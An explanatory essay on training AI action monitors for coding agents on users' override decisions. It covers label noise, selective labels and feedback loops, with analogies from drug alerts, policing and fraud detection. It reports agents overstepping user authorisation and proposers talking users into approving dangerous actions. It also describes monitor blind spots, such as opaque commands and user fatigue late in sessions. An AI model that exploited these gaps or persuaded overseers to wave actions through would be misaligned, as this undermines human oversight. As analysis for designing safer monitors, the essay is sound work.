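# Training AI monitors on human override decisions: the objections, the case in favour, and the alternatives

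## The proposer, the monitor, the user and the override log

An AI monitor is a model or classifier that checks the actions another AI system proposes and blocks those that look dangerous. The clearest examples so far come from coding agents, which are programs built on a language model that write code and run commands on a user's behalf. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both offer a mode in which a monitor handles the requests that users once had to approve one by one. The monitor gets some requests wrong. When it blocks an action the user wanted, the user can usually allow it anyway or report the block as a false alarm, and the software can record either response.

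Each such record contains an action, the monitor's verdict on it, and a person's correction, so it looks like a ready-made training example. Some vendors train the monitor on these corrections, while others store them and change the monitor only by hand. The choice matters because a monitor that learns the wrong lesson from its corrections will let through the actions it is meant to stop.

The *proposer* is the AI system that does the task and proposes actions, and the *monitor* is a separate model that allows or blocks them. An *override* is a user's decision to let a blocked action go ahead. A *false-positive mark* is a user's statement that a block was mistaken, whether or not the action then runs. The *override log* records blocks, overrides and false-positive marks. *Override training* means updating a monitor using overrides or false-positive marks as labels.

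### One force push, from proposal to log entry

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to clean up a pull request, which is a set of code changes waiting for review. The agent tidies the changes on the developer's machine and then asks to force-push the branch. An ordinary push adds new work to the branch's history on the shared server, but a force push replaces that history with the agent's version, which removes from the branch any work a colleague has added in the meantime.

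Most actions never reach the monitor. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, read-only actions and most file edits in the working directory run without review, as do most actions that match a rule the user has already written. The monitor blocks force pushes by default. The proposer receives a reason with the block, often just the name of the rule, and can look for a safer route, such as pushing to a new branch, or stop and ask.

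In Claude Code, the user can mark the force push for a retry in a list of recent denials, or approve it with a specific instruction. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, "You can force-push" leaves the block in place, whereas an instruction to force-push this particular branch counts as explicit intent. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the override covers the exact denied action for one retry, and the retry goes through the monitor again. The monitor receives the override as context and can still deny the action if its policy doesn't let the user override that kind of denial.

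By default, the log entry contains little detail. Claude Code can export an event for each permission decision, and Anthropic lists its fields as the tool's name, "accept" or "reject", and the source of the decision. When the user is prompted, the source field distinguishes a one-time yes from a "don't ask again", and a plain no from a prompt that the user dismissed without answering. The command appears only if the organisation turns on detailed logging. Without it, the entry for our force push would show that somebody accepted a shell command, but not which one. OpenAI's security team keeps comparable records for Codex, and OpenAI (2026) describes using them to investigate alerts and to find where the rollout needs tuning.

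Claude Code users can report false positives separately, through a feedback command, and Anthropic reserves the right to use what they send to improve its products.

Retraining, the last step, is optional. Dynamo AI sells guardrails, which monitor what goes into and comes out of a language model. It says users mark each flag as correct or incorrect, and the marks are then used to fine-tune the guardrail further. This is override training in its basic form. By contrast, Future AGI's *Guardrail fires on the wrong requests*, a troubleshooting guide for a competing product, says that a false-positive mark there is "a record, not a control", and that an operator who wants a different verdict has to change the settings.

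### Counting the mistakes

A monitor can fail in two ways. It can block a benign action, which is a false positive, or allow a dangerous one, which is a false negative. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives rates for both, measured on 10,000 real tool calls by employees and on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone past what the user authorised. Turned back into approximate counts, and taking all 10,000 calls as benign, they look like this:

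| | Monitor blocks | Monitor allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign actions | 40 (false positives) | 9,960 | 10,000 |
| Dangerous actions | 43 | 9 (false negatives) | 52 |

The false-positive rate is 40 out of 10,000, or 0.4%. The false-negative rate is 9 out of 52, or about 17%. Recall, the share of dangerous actions that the monitor blocks, is therefore about 83%. The two rows come from separate collections, so the table doesn't show how often dangerous actions occur in ordinary work, and dividing the 43 correct blocks by the 83 total blocks would not give a sound estimate of how many blocks are justified in practice.

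Recall also depends heavily on which dangerous actions the tester picks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which the same product blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor had a recall of 90.3% on synthetic cases of an overeager agent and 99.3% on synthetic attacks that plant hostile instructions in what the agent reads.

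The threshold is the level of suspicion at which the monitor blocks. In many classifiers it is a cutoff on the output score, but when the monitor is a prompted language model, an instruction can set it. Claude Code's monitor has a quick first stage, prompted to "err on the side of blocking", and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first flagged. Anthropic measured the first stage alone at 8.5% false positives and 6.6% false negatives. Adding the second stage removed about 810 false alarms per 10,000 calls and let through about five more of the 52 dangerous actions. Any change that makes a monitor more lenient trades fewer false alarms for more missed dangers, and the user notices only the false alarms, because they interrupt the work and missed dangers usually don't.

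### What an override can change

The smallest effect the developer's approval can have is to let this one force push run. The next one is still blocked. Codex and Claude Code both work this way by default.

The approval can also create a standing exception. A user who chooses "don't ask again" saves a rule that lets matching commands through from then on. In Claude Code, users and administrators can also write exceptions in plain prose, or list the organisation's servers and repositories, and the monitor takes these entries into account. For noisy cases, OpenAI similarly recommends adding narrow rules for safe routine commands rather than teaching the monitor to keep approving them. Standing exceptions can be reckless, but somebody chose each one, and anybody with access can read or delete the exceptions in the settings file.

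After several blocks, Claude Code offers to draft such entries from the project's files and the commands in recent sessions, and the user accepts or discards the draft as a whole. It seems right to count this borderline case as a standing exception too, since a person approves readable text that goes into their own settings, although the distinction is weak if the user accepts the draft without reading it.

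Changing the monitor's threshold has a larger effect. An operator's software might relax the threshold whenever users override more than half of a week's blocks. The developer's click would then make the monitor slightly more lenient about everything, including uploads and deletions unrelated to git.

Finally, the override can change the monitor's weights or its general instructions. The force push becomes a training example with the label "allow", and the monitor generalises from it to other people's branches, and perhaps to commands that resemble a force push. Nobody can predict how far it will generalise, and the change can't be undone by deleting a single line. Only changes to the threshold, weights or general instructions count as override training. A product can honour every override on the spot and store any number of standing exceptions without doing override training.

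Users cannot override some blocks. Claude Code has a category of hard denials that users cannot clear by stating their intent. The category includes sending private data to outside parties. These actions never produce an override label, even when the monitor misjudges them.

### Labels, rewards and test cases

Override training uses human decisions as labels for the monitor. Developers can put the same decisions to two other uses, and the risks differ.

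Override decisions can serve as reward for the proposer, so that it learns to attempt more of what users approve and less of what they refuse. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that when commercial customers explicitly report feedback, the company may train its models on their chats and coding sessions. A complaint about a wrongful block could therefore end up in the proposer's training data. Training the proposer is also hard to separate from training the monitor, because Claude Code's monitor is itself a general-purpose Claude model with a special prompt. Feedback used to train the model family might affect both.

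The decisions can also serve as test cases. To measure how often their monitor blocks actions unnecessarily, Trębacz and colleagues tested it on actions that users had approved in a sample of internal Codex sessions from March 2026. It approved 99.1% of the requests that needed review. They also track user overrides in production, along with added delay and rejection rates, to measure friction. Anthropic drew its 52 dangerous actions partly from sessions in which an employee had said no. A test doesn't change the monitor unless somebody acts on the score, but errors in the human decisions still distort that score.

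### How many overrides there are to learn from

OpenAI's account of its own use of Codex includes an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can work freely because it cannot reach the network or most of the disk. The monitor reviewed the other 720, which needed to go outside the sandbox, and approved 713 and denied 7. After 4 of the denials the agent continued by a safer path, and after the other 3 it stopped to ask the user.

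So a user usually has occasion to override a denial in 3 of every 10,000 actions. The user could go back and override the other 4 denials, but has little reason to once the work has moved on. Even if the user overrides every time, it takes more than three million actions to collect a thousand override labels. A big vendor has that many actions. Anthropic reports that about one session in ten at the payroll company Gusto included a denial. At that rate, a large customer base would produce plenty of data.

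The composition of the data is the harder problem. Those 3 actions are unusual because each had to leave the sandbox, look dangerous to the monitor, and leave the proposer without an acceptable alternative. The 713 approved actions carry no override mark, although they include any dangerous action that the monitor missed. Statisticians call such labels selective because they exist only for cases singled out by an earlier decision, in this case the monitor's own.

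### What "fixed" means, and what the dispute is about

The alternative to override training is a fixed monitor, one whose weights, instructions and threshold change only in a reviewed release and never automatically in response to overrides. A fixed monitor can still be updated. Since first describing its monitor, Anthropic has switched it to a newer Claude model by default, and its built-in rules change from release to release. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the monitor and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that had worked. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, chiefly by giving it more context about the environment it protects, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overrides can inform such a release,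 provided people examine them and test the result. A fixed monitor can also reach different verdicts on the same command in different contexts. For example, it may block a force push when the request is vague but allow it once the user has named the branch.

One argument for learning from overrides is that the developer knows things the monitor often has no way to find out, such as whether anyone else works on the branch or whether an unfamiliar server belongs to the company. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the monitor lacks context about the user's infrastructure. Overrides supply that context from real work, with no extra effort, and keep supplying it as the work changes. People's decisions also appear regular enough to learn. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied when people let an agent use their data, and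 found that individual preferences stayed fairly consistent within a context and agreed with those of other participants. Their model predicted permission decisions with 85.1% accuracy, and with 94.4% where its confidence was high. A monitor that never learns also creates a safety risk, because frustrated users switch it off or write rules that make it ineffective. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command that begins with "python", which permits nearly anything.

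The first argument for a fixed monitor is that an override shows only that the user wanted to proceed, not that the action was safe. Users who approve 97% of permission prompts are not examining each one closely. Overrides also apply only to blocked actions, so they never correct the monitor for allowing a dangerous one. Training on them would steadily push the monitor to permit more, with hardly any pressure to permit less. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its own monitor had missed, it found that in most cases the monitor had identified the danger but mistaken an earlier remark or approval for consent. Training on approvals would presumably make this error more common. The proposer also influences the labels, because it chooses which actions to propose and talks to the user who decides whether to override. A monitor trained on those decisions is therefore learning partly from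 the system it is supposed to check.

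## What an override says about the action

When the developer from the earlier example lets the force push go ahead, override training labels the command "allow". That label is correct if the monitor was wrong to block the command. But developers also override blocks for other reasons, and the log entry looks the same in every case.

### Why people override

Training on an override assumes that the monitor was wrong. In that case, nobody else uses the branch, the developer knows this, and the force push destroys nothing of value.

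Sometimes the danger is real and the developer accepts it. A colleague may have pushed work that morning, but the release is due and the colleague probably has a copy. That can be a sensible decision, yet the command is exactly as dangerous as the monitor judged it to be, and the next developer to run it may have no copy to fall back on. (An override can also supply permission that was missing when the monitor decided, in which case the block was correct at the time.)

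Hospital records suggest that accepted risk is common. Prescribing software warns doctors when an order might harm the patient, and they can override the warning, often by picking a reason from a list. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted a year of warnings about drug combinations at a Saudi hospital. Doctors overrode 6,551 of 7,098. The most common reason, given for 33% of overrides, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. For another 27.1%, the reason was that they would adjust the dose as recommended. So in about 60% of overrides, doctors dismissed the warning but said they would follow its advice. Override training would count all of these warnings as false alarms.

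People also override monitors because they are tired or in a hurry. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved without close review more often than the others. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115, and found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. This weakens the argument for override training that people's permission decisions are regular enough to predict, because a decision can be predictable even when it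 comes from tiredness or haste.

Other users pay attention but misunderstand the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that approval prompts too uninformative for users to judge contributed to 31 of them. Some of the commands were long and tangled. Others were short but didn't show what they would do, such as "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

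Finally, the proposer may have talked the user into the override. Anthropic removes the proposer's prose from what its monitor reads, so that the proposer can't argue for a dangerous action with a claim like "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". The user still reads that prose. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, expect a tired overseer to accept such explanations as long as they are fluent. Persuasion and fatigue would then be hard to tell apart, even for someone watching the user.

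### Dangerous commands in front of 1,053 testers

To measure how often people approve dangerous actions, a researcher has to know which actions are dangerous. Anthropic made sure of this in the August 2026 test that produced the 89% recall figure given earlier. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

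The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. The monitor blocked 937 of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that the monitor blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that the monitor allowed, and the remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Monitor blocks | Monitor allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refuses | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approves | 800 | 110 | 910 |
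| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Override training takes its labels from blocked actions, so the closest match here is the 937 commands that the monitor blocked. The testers approved 85.4% of them. Asking the testers about the actions that the monitor allowed would not have helped much either, because they caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the monitor missed.

Testers also blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. Anthropic attributes the drop to fatigue, which is plausible. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

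Figures from ordinary use also suggest that people approve some actions out of habit. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported when it first described the monitor. Yet they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they are evidently able to say no. Habit can't explain all of the 97%, because most permission prompts concern safe, routine commands, and people reject plans for being clumsy or irrelevant as well as for being dangerous. The planted command is so useful because an approval rate alone doesn't show how much users checked.

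Anthropic paid for the study and used it to justify making its own monitor the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no project of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. Knowing they were being evaluated may also have made them more careful. The most important limit for override training is that the testers answered ordinary prompts, without being told that a monitor had judged the command dangerous. A user who reads "blocked: force push over shared history" has been warned, and might refuse more often than 13.6% of the time. But a user who looks for the block in a list of recent denials has usually already decided to override it.

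Two other pieces of evidence make it harder to attribute the result to the test environment. Anthropic took real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was as serious as damaging a production system. Of the sessions with the monitor, 2.4% did. Because these sessions were flagged and a model graded them, the percentages are weak evidence about everyday work, but the approvals came from real use. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by a researcher named Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A human had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped.

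### What reviewers found in hospitals

People who override a drug warning are overriding an explicit objection, unlike the people in the coding study. Reviewers can later check the patient's chart to judge whether the override was appropriate.

Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, studied three years of warnings at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Staff overrode 73.3% of the warnings about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Across all the types of warning studied, about 60% of overrides were appropriate, but the figure was 98% for duplicate-drug warnings and 2.2% for suggestions to change a drug because of the patient's kidney function.

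*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at primary care, where the software had already screened out many unimportant interaction warnings. Reviewers examined 496 overrides from the 62 providers who overrode warnings most often, and judged 338 (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks including heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of this kind. The share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4% to 100%. It varied widely even for the same type of warning in the same type of ward. One intensive-care study found 27% of kidney-related overrides appropriate, and a later one found 87.5%. Five studies looked for harm to patients, and the review lists increased harm from inappropriate overrides in all five. The reviewers in these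 studies were consistent with one another, with agreement scores from 0.79 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This suggests that a reviewer can usually find out whether an override was justified, but has to look at the case to do so.

One might hope that an explicit false-positive mark is cleaner than a bare override, since the user has gone to the trouble of claiming that the warning was wrong. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) tested almost exactly this. Staff in six intensive-care units could give "Inaccurate warning" as their reason for an override. They seldom did, in 268 of 26,501 overrides, and only 22 of 493 providers used it at all. Reviewers examined the 93 cases that involved allergies, doses or drug interactions, and agreed with the provider in 61 of them, or 66%:

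| Type of warning | Marked "Inaccurate warning" | Override appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 48 | 40 |
| Dose | 30 | 21 |
| Drug interaction | 15 | 0 |

The marks on allergy warnings were valuable. They exposed outdated allergy lists and a seafood reaction recorded as an iodine allergy. The marks on drug-interaction warnings were all wrong, because all 15 warnings were accurate and applied to the patient. The study suggests that staff may have called these warnings inaccurate because intensive-care patients are closely watched anyway. If so, they were accepting a risk but reporting an error in the warning. A system trained on the marks would have improved its allergy warnings but also learned to stop warning about dangerous drug combinations.

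A log can also miss overrides. In another hospital study, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, many physicians who appeared to have heeded a warning later prescribed the same drug again, so the researchers counted any identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. Developers can similarly run a blocked command themselves in another window. So if a log shows no override of a block, the user may have agreed with the block, ignored it or worked around it.

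Drug warnings are cruder than a monitor built on a language model and raise far more false alarms. If anything, this difference makes the comparison less reassuring. As a monitor improves, more of its blocks are correct, so if users keep overriding at the same rate, more of their overrides will be mistakes.

### The arithmetic of label noise

Label noise is disagreement between the recorded label and the truth it is meant to record. The numbers above allow a rough estimate of how much label noise there is in override training.

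Suppose that half of 1,000 blocked actions are dangerous, and that users approve 86.4% of the dangerous ones, the rate in Anthropic's study, and 97% of the safe ones. The 97% is the approval rate for all permission prompts, and applying it to safe actions is an assumption.

| | Overridden | Block upheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 432 | 68 | 500 |
| Safe | 485 | 15 | 500 |
| Total | 917 | 83 | 1,000 |

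Of the 917 overrides, 432 (47%) fall on dangerous actions. We assumed a 50% chance that any given block was correct, so an override lowers the estimate by three percentage points. The shift is also small under other starting assumptions. If 90% of the blocks are correct, 89% of the overrides fall on dangerous actions, and if 10% are correct, 9% do. At these approval rates, an override carries almost no information about the action. A refusal to override is much more informative, because 68 of the 83 upheld blocks (82%) are on dangerous actions, but there are few refusals to learn from.

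Suppose a monitor trained on these labels learns to tell every dangerous action from every safe one. Suppose it is also calibrated, meaning that its output matches how often users uphold a block. It then outputs 0.136 for a dangerous action and 0.03 for a safe one. If the developer keeps the usual rule of blocking whatever scores above 0.5, this monitor blocks nothing. It has made no error by the standard of its training data, in which users let nearly everything through.

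### Moving the threshold

A defender of override training can rightly point out that the monitor in the example still scores every dangerous action higher than every safe one. The fault is in the cut-off, which is easy to change.

The reply can be made exact. Let *p* be the true probability that an action is dangerous and *r* the probability that the user upholds the block. If the chance of a refusal depends only on whether the action is dangerous, then

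*r* = 0.136*p* + 0.03(1 − *p*) = 0.03 + 0.106*p*.

Because *r* rises with *p*, the noise can't change the order in which the monitor ranks actions. A developer who wants to block any action that is more likely dangerous than not puts *p* = 0.5 into the formula and gets a cut-off of 0.083. One who thinks a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm uses *p* = 0.1 and gets about 0.041. With either cut-off, the monitor in the example works perfectly again. Machine-learning researchers call this error class-conditional noise, and it is the easiest kind to repair.

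The repair requires the two refusal rates, but the override log doesn't contain them because it doesn't record which actions were really dangerous. If some actions are plainly dangerous and others plainly safe, a well-trained monitor's highest and lowest scores will be close to the two rates. Another way to estimate the rates is to plant cases known to be dangerous or safe. Mitchell and colleagues propose showing overseers deliberate errors to see whether they catch them, much as Anthropic did with its testers.

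Even with the correct rates, the correction magnifies errors. *r* rises only from 0.03 for an action that is certainly safe to 0.136 for one that is certainly dangerous, so an error of one percentage point in the monitor's estimate of *r* becomes an error of more than nine points in the corrected estimate of *p*. A vendor with millions of users can collect enough labels to keep this error tolerable. If this were the only difficulty, override training would be sound, though expensive.

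### Where the correction fails

The formula assumes that users are equally likely to refuse every dangerous action. The evidence on why people override gives little support for that.

Suppose that half of the 500 dangerous actions are obviously dangerous from their text, like a command to delete the home directory, and half are opaque, like "python3 setup.py". Suppose also that half of the safe actions look alarming and half look routine. The refusal rates below are invented, but their averages are the same as before, 13.6% for dangerous actions and 3% for safe ones.

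| Blocked actions (250 of each) | Share users refuse |
|---|---|
| Dangerous and obvious | 25% |
| Safe but alarming | 5% |
| Dangerous but opaque | 2.2% |
| Safe and routine | 1% |

The corrected cut-off of 0.083 now blocks only the obvious dangers, and recall on these actions falls to 50%. To catch the opaque dangers, the cut-off has to go below 0.022, where the monitor also blocks all 250 of the safe but alarming actions. The monitor ranks the actions wrongly because it has learned how alarming a command looks to a user rather than how dangerous it is, and more data would only reinforce this ranking. The dangers it misses are also the ones where the user most needs a monitor, because the user can't read the command.

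Session length causes a similar problem. With the study's override rates for dangerous commands, 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 prompts, a single cut-off of 0.083 flags the early commands and misses the late ones. A monitor can learn this pattern even without being given the session length, because some commands usually come at the end of a job. Developers tend to clean up branches and push when the work is done, so the monitor would learn to rate a force push as safe partly because people are tired when they see it.

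A developer can adjust for this because the software records how many prompts came before. It could use a separate cut-off for long sessions, or give less weight to a click made half a second after a long command appears. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking review times for a related purpose, to detect when an overseer's attention is failing, but they warn that such measures amount to workplace surveillance and can become targets. Late in a session, though, users' decisions contain little information about which actions are dangerous. If users refuse 5% of dangerous actions and 3% of safe ones, an error of one percentage point in the monitor's estimate of the chance of refusal becomes an error of 50 points in the corrected risk.

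The wording of the request is harder to deal with. The same command can come with an explanation that reassures the user or one that doesn't. A monitor like Anthropic's, which never sees the proposer's prose, can't tell the resulting overrides apart. It learns the average response to the command, which depends on how persuasive the proposer has been lately. A refusal rate measured with one proposer may therefore be wrong for the next.

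Another possible remedy is to trust overrides only where many users agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) develops a version of this for child-abuse hotlines, where a single call worker decides whether each report deserves an investigation. The method trains a model to predict the workers' decisions, then checks whether a confident prediction rests on the past decisions of many workers or only a few. The final system learns from the workers where they appear to agree, and from recorded outcomes elsewhere. It was significantly more precise on cases that the workers considered high-risk but the recorded outcomes didn't fully capture.

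The method assumes that people who agree are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that agreement can also come from shared mistakes or biases, and that it's impossible to tell which from the decisions alone. The assumption may be reasonable for the call workers, who are trained to judge risk and have time to do it, but it works badly for opaque commands. In the table above, users approve 97.8% of the dangerous but opaque actions, so a filter for agreement would treat those labels as some of the most reliable in the log.

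The refusal rate would then have to be measured separately for each combination of command type, session stage and request style. Estimating a rate of about 5% with a standard error of one percentage point takes roughly 475 planted commands for each combination. Whoever chooses which kinds of command to plant will also tend to think of dangers that are already easy to recognise. Alternatively, reviewers could examine a sample of real blocked actions, as the hospital reviewers did with charts. Their judgements would show how far to trust the overrides, but they would also be better labels than the overrides, so a developer could train the monitor on them directly.

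## How retraining on overrides shifts the monitor

An override log has no labels for the actions that the monitor allowed, and it would still have none if careful reviewers corrected the labels it does have. When the monitor allows a force push that wipes out a colleague's work, nobody sees a prompt and the log gets no new entry. Retraining on the log therefore mostly teaches the monitor to block less, which means it collects fewer labels for the next round of training.

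### Labels only where the monitor blocked

The usual example of selective labels is bail. A court finds out whether a defendant reoffends while awaiting trial only if a judge releases him. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) states the problem formally. Let *X* be the information a model receives about a case, *Y* the outcome it should predict, and *D* = 1 the cases with an observed outcome. The developer wants P(*Y* | *X*), the chance of the outcome among all cases like this one. Training on observed outcomes gives P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance among only those similar cases whose outcomes an earlier decision made observable.

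In an override log, *D* = 1 means the monitor blocked the action. If the monitor decides from *X* alone, the two quantities agree at every value of *X* where it blocks. The log has no data for the values where it allows the action, so a retrained monitor has to extrapolate from the blocked actions. The extrapolation may be right, but no one can check it from the log.

Medicine has a similar problem, called verification bias. If only patients who test positive have a biopsy, nobody finds the cancers that the test missed, and the test appears to miss none. Recall computed from an override log is always 100% for the same reason, because every dangerous action in the log is one that the monitor blocked.

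A model trained on selected cases can also learn something false about the rest. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), using patients whose doctors had sent them for an invasive test of the heart's arteries. The models predicted which of these patients would need a stent or a bypass, and scored from 0.740 to 0.770 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. Among patients who had no such test, the scores fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than guessing. Some of the drop may come from a change in the outcome being predicted. Nobody had examined the untested patients' arteries, so the study used serious heart events within 30 days instead.

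Schubert and colleagues' proposed explanation is that doctors order the invasive test for a patient with a normal ECG only when something else worries them, such as the symptoms, so normal ECGs in the training data are associated with disease. The same problem can arise when a monitor's labels come from blocks by another monitor that had more information. Suppose a vendor takes the log of blocks from a large monitor that read both the commands and the conversation, and uses it to train a small, fast monitor that reads only commands. The large monitor blocked the harmless-looking commands in that log because the conversation was alarming. If users upheld those blocks, the small monitor could become more likely to block harmless-looking commands in general.

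### A worked example

Suppose the monitor blocks 100 actions of each of four kinds in a month. The numbers of dangerous actions below are invented, and the numbers of overrides follow from the approval rates used earlier, 86.4% for dangerous actions and 97% for safe ones.

| Kind of action | Dangerous | Safe | Users override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package installs | 5 | 95 | 96 |
| Force pushes | 20 | 80 | 95 |
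| Deployment changes | 50 | 50 | 92 |
| Backup deletions | 90 | 10 | 87 |
| Total (before rounding) | 165 | 235 | 371 |

To reduce interruptions, the developer adopts a plausible rule and stops blocking any kind of action for which users override more than 90% of blocks. This removes blocks on the first three kinds. If the same 400 actions come up next month, users override about 87 blocks instead of 371, and false alarms fall from 235 to 10. But the monitor no longer blocks 75 of the 165 dangerous actions, so its recall on these four kinds drops from 100% to 55%.

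The update looks successful to a developer who relies on the log, which shows the fall in overrides but not the fall in recall. The only dangerous actions in the log are the 90 that the monitor still blocks, so recall computed from the log is still 100%.

A careful developer can get the first update right by replacing the 90% cut-off, but problems can still arise later. With the corrected cut-off from the previous section, the monitor would keep blocking whatever users refuse more than 8.3% of the time. It would stop blocking package installs and force pushes, and deployment changes would fall exactly at the cut-off, which is what a developer who weighs both kinds of error equally should want. But once the monitor stops blocking force pushes, they will never produce another label. The log would look the same even if the team doubled in size and half of the force pushes began destroying somebody's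 commits.

Bad luck can have the same permanent effect. Users override about 87% of the blocks on backup deletions, but the rate varies from month to month, and in a batch of 100 blocks they override more than 90 about 18% of the time. After one such month, the 90% rule makes the monitor permanently stop blocking backup deletions, the most dangerous kind of action. The chance of this happening within four months is about 55%. Later updates can correct the opposite mistake, because an action that the monitor wrongly keeps blocking continues to produce overrides.

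A real monitor doesn't sort actions neatly into four kinds. It would probably keep blocking some force pushes for a while, and those blocks would still produce labels, which would slow the shift without changing its direction.

### The same loop in policing

Police departments have used software that predicts where crime will occur, sends officers there, and adds what they find to its data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each of two areas. Each day a ball is drawn at random, and the officer visits the area matching its colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

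When both areas have the same crime rate, the urn settles on a random split rather than an even one, with odds that depend only on the balls it held at the start. If it started with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. Even a small difference in crime rates makes the result more extreme. With rates of 10% and 11%, the second area eventually gets every patrol, although its fair share would be about 52%. In a simulation of two areas based on drug crime in Oakland, one area ended up with all the patrols when it should have received 56.7%.

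In the urn model, the officer always discovers crime at the true rate, so the distortion comes entirely from collecting evidence only where the officer goes. The comparison with a monitor isn't exact, because finding a crime attracts more patrols, whereas an override leads the monitor to block less. But in both systems past decisions determine where new evidence can come from, so a small difference or an early chance event can become permanent. The problem is arguably worse for the monitor, because an action it has stopped blocking has no chance of being reviewed, while an area with one ball left in the urn still has some chance of a visit.

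### What investigators teach a fraud detector

With overrides, it is hard to separate the harm done by bad labels from the harm done by selective ones. Card fraud allows a cleaner test because the labels are more reliable. A bank's classifier flags suspicious purchases, and investigators phone the cardholders, who usually know whether they made the purchase. Nearly all of the problem is therefore that only flagged purchases get checked.

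In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues studied more than 75 million online purchases, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. One classifier learned only from the purchases on those cards. Some others also learned from the rest of the purchases, and some learned only from complete sets of older purchases. The labels for these older purchases arrive later, after cardholders have had time to dispute a charge.

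The classifier trained on investigated cards was better than these at filling its short list of alerts with real fraud, but it was by far the worst of the classifiers tested at ranking all purchases from most to least suspicious. An investigator's caseload consists of fraud and legitimate purchases that look like fraud, so the classifier had learned to tell those two apart but had learned little about ordinary purchases.

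This result partly supports override training. Feedback from investigators was recent and informative, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues got better alerts by averaging the feedback classifier with one trained on the delayed labels than by using either alone. Systems that diluted the feedback often did worse. But the fraud detector has a second source of labels that covers everything, including the fraud it missed. An override log has no second source unless somebody builds one. A monitor also has to judge every action that reaches it, while a fraud team has good reason to care most about the short list, since it can't investigate anything else and may start ignoring alerts if too many are false.

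### Rewarding the monitor for agreement

Besides fitting the monitor to labels, a developer might reward it directly for blocks that users uphold. The result depends on how the developer scores them. Suppose the monitor gains a point for each upheld block and loses one for each override. Even when an action is certainly dangerous, users uphold the block only 13.6% of the time, so the monitor loses an average of 0.728 points by blocking it and does best under this reward by blocking nothing.

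The developer could instead score the monitor on the share of its blocks that users uphold, so that overrides don't accumulate as losses. In the previous section's invented example, users refused 25% of the obvious dangers, 5% of the safe but alarming actions and only 2.2% of the opaque dangers. A monitor that blocks everything has 8.3% of its blocks upheld. If it blocks only the obvious dangers, its score triples to 25%, but it lets every opaque danger through. This scoring also rewards blocking a safe but alarming action more than blocking an opaque danger.

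This is Goodhart pressure, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its purpose once a system is optimised for it. It can happen without the monitor having a hidden aim, because training strengthens whatever raises the score, and accurately predicting what users will tolerate raises it more reliably than accurately predicting danger. The fraud classifier shows a milder version of the same pattern, but selection alone caused it, and nobody was rewarding the classifier for agreement.

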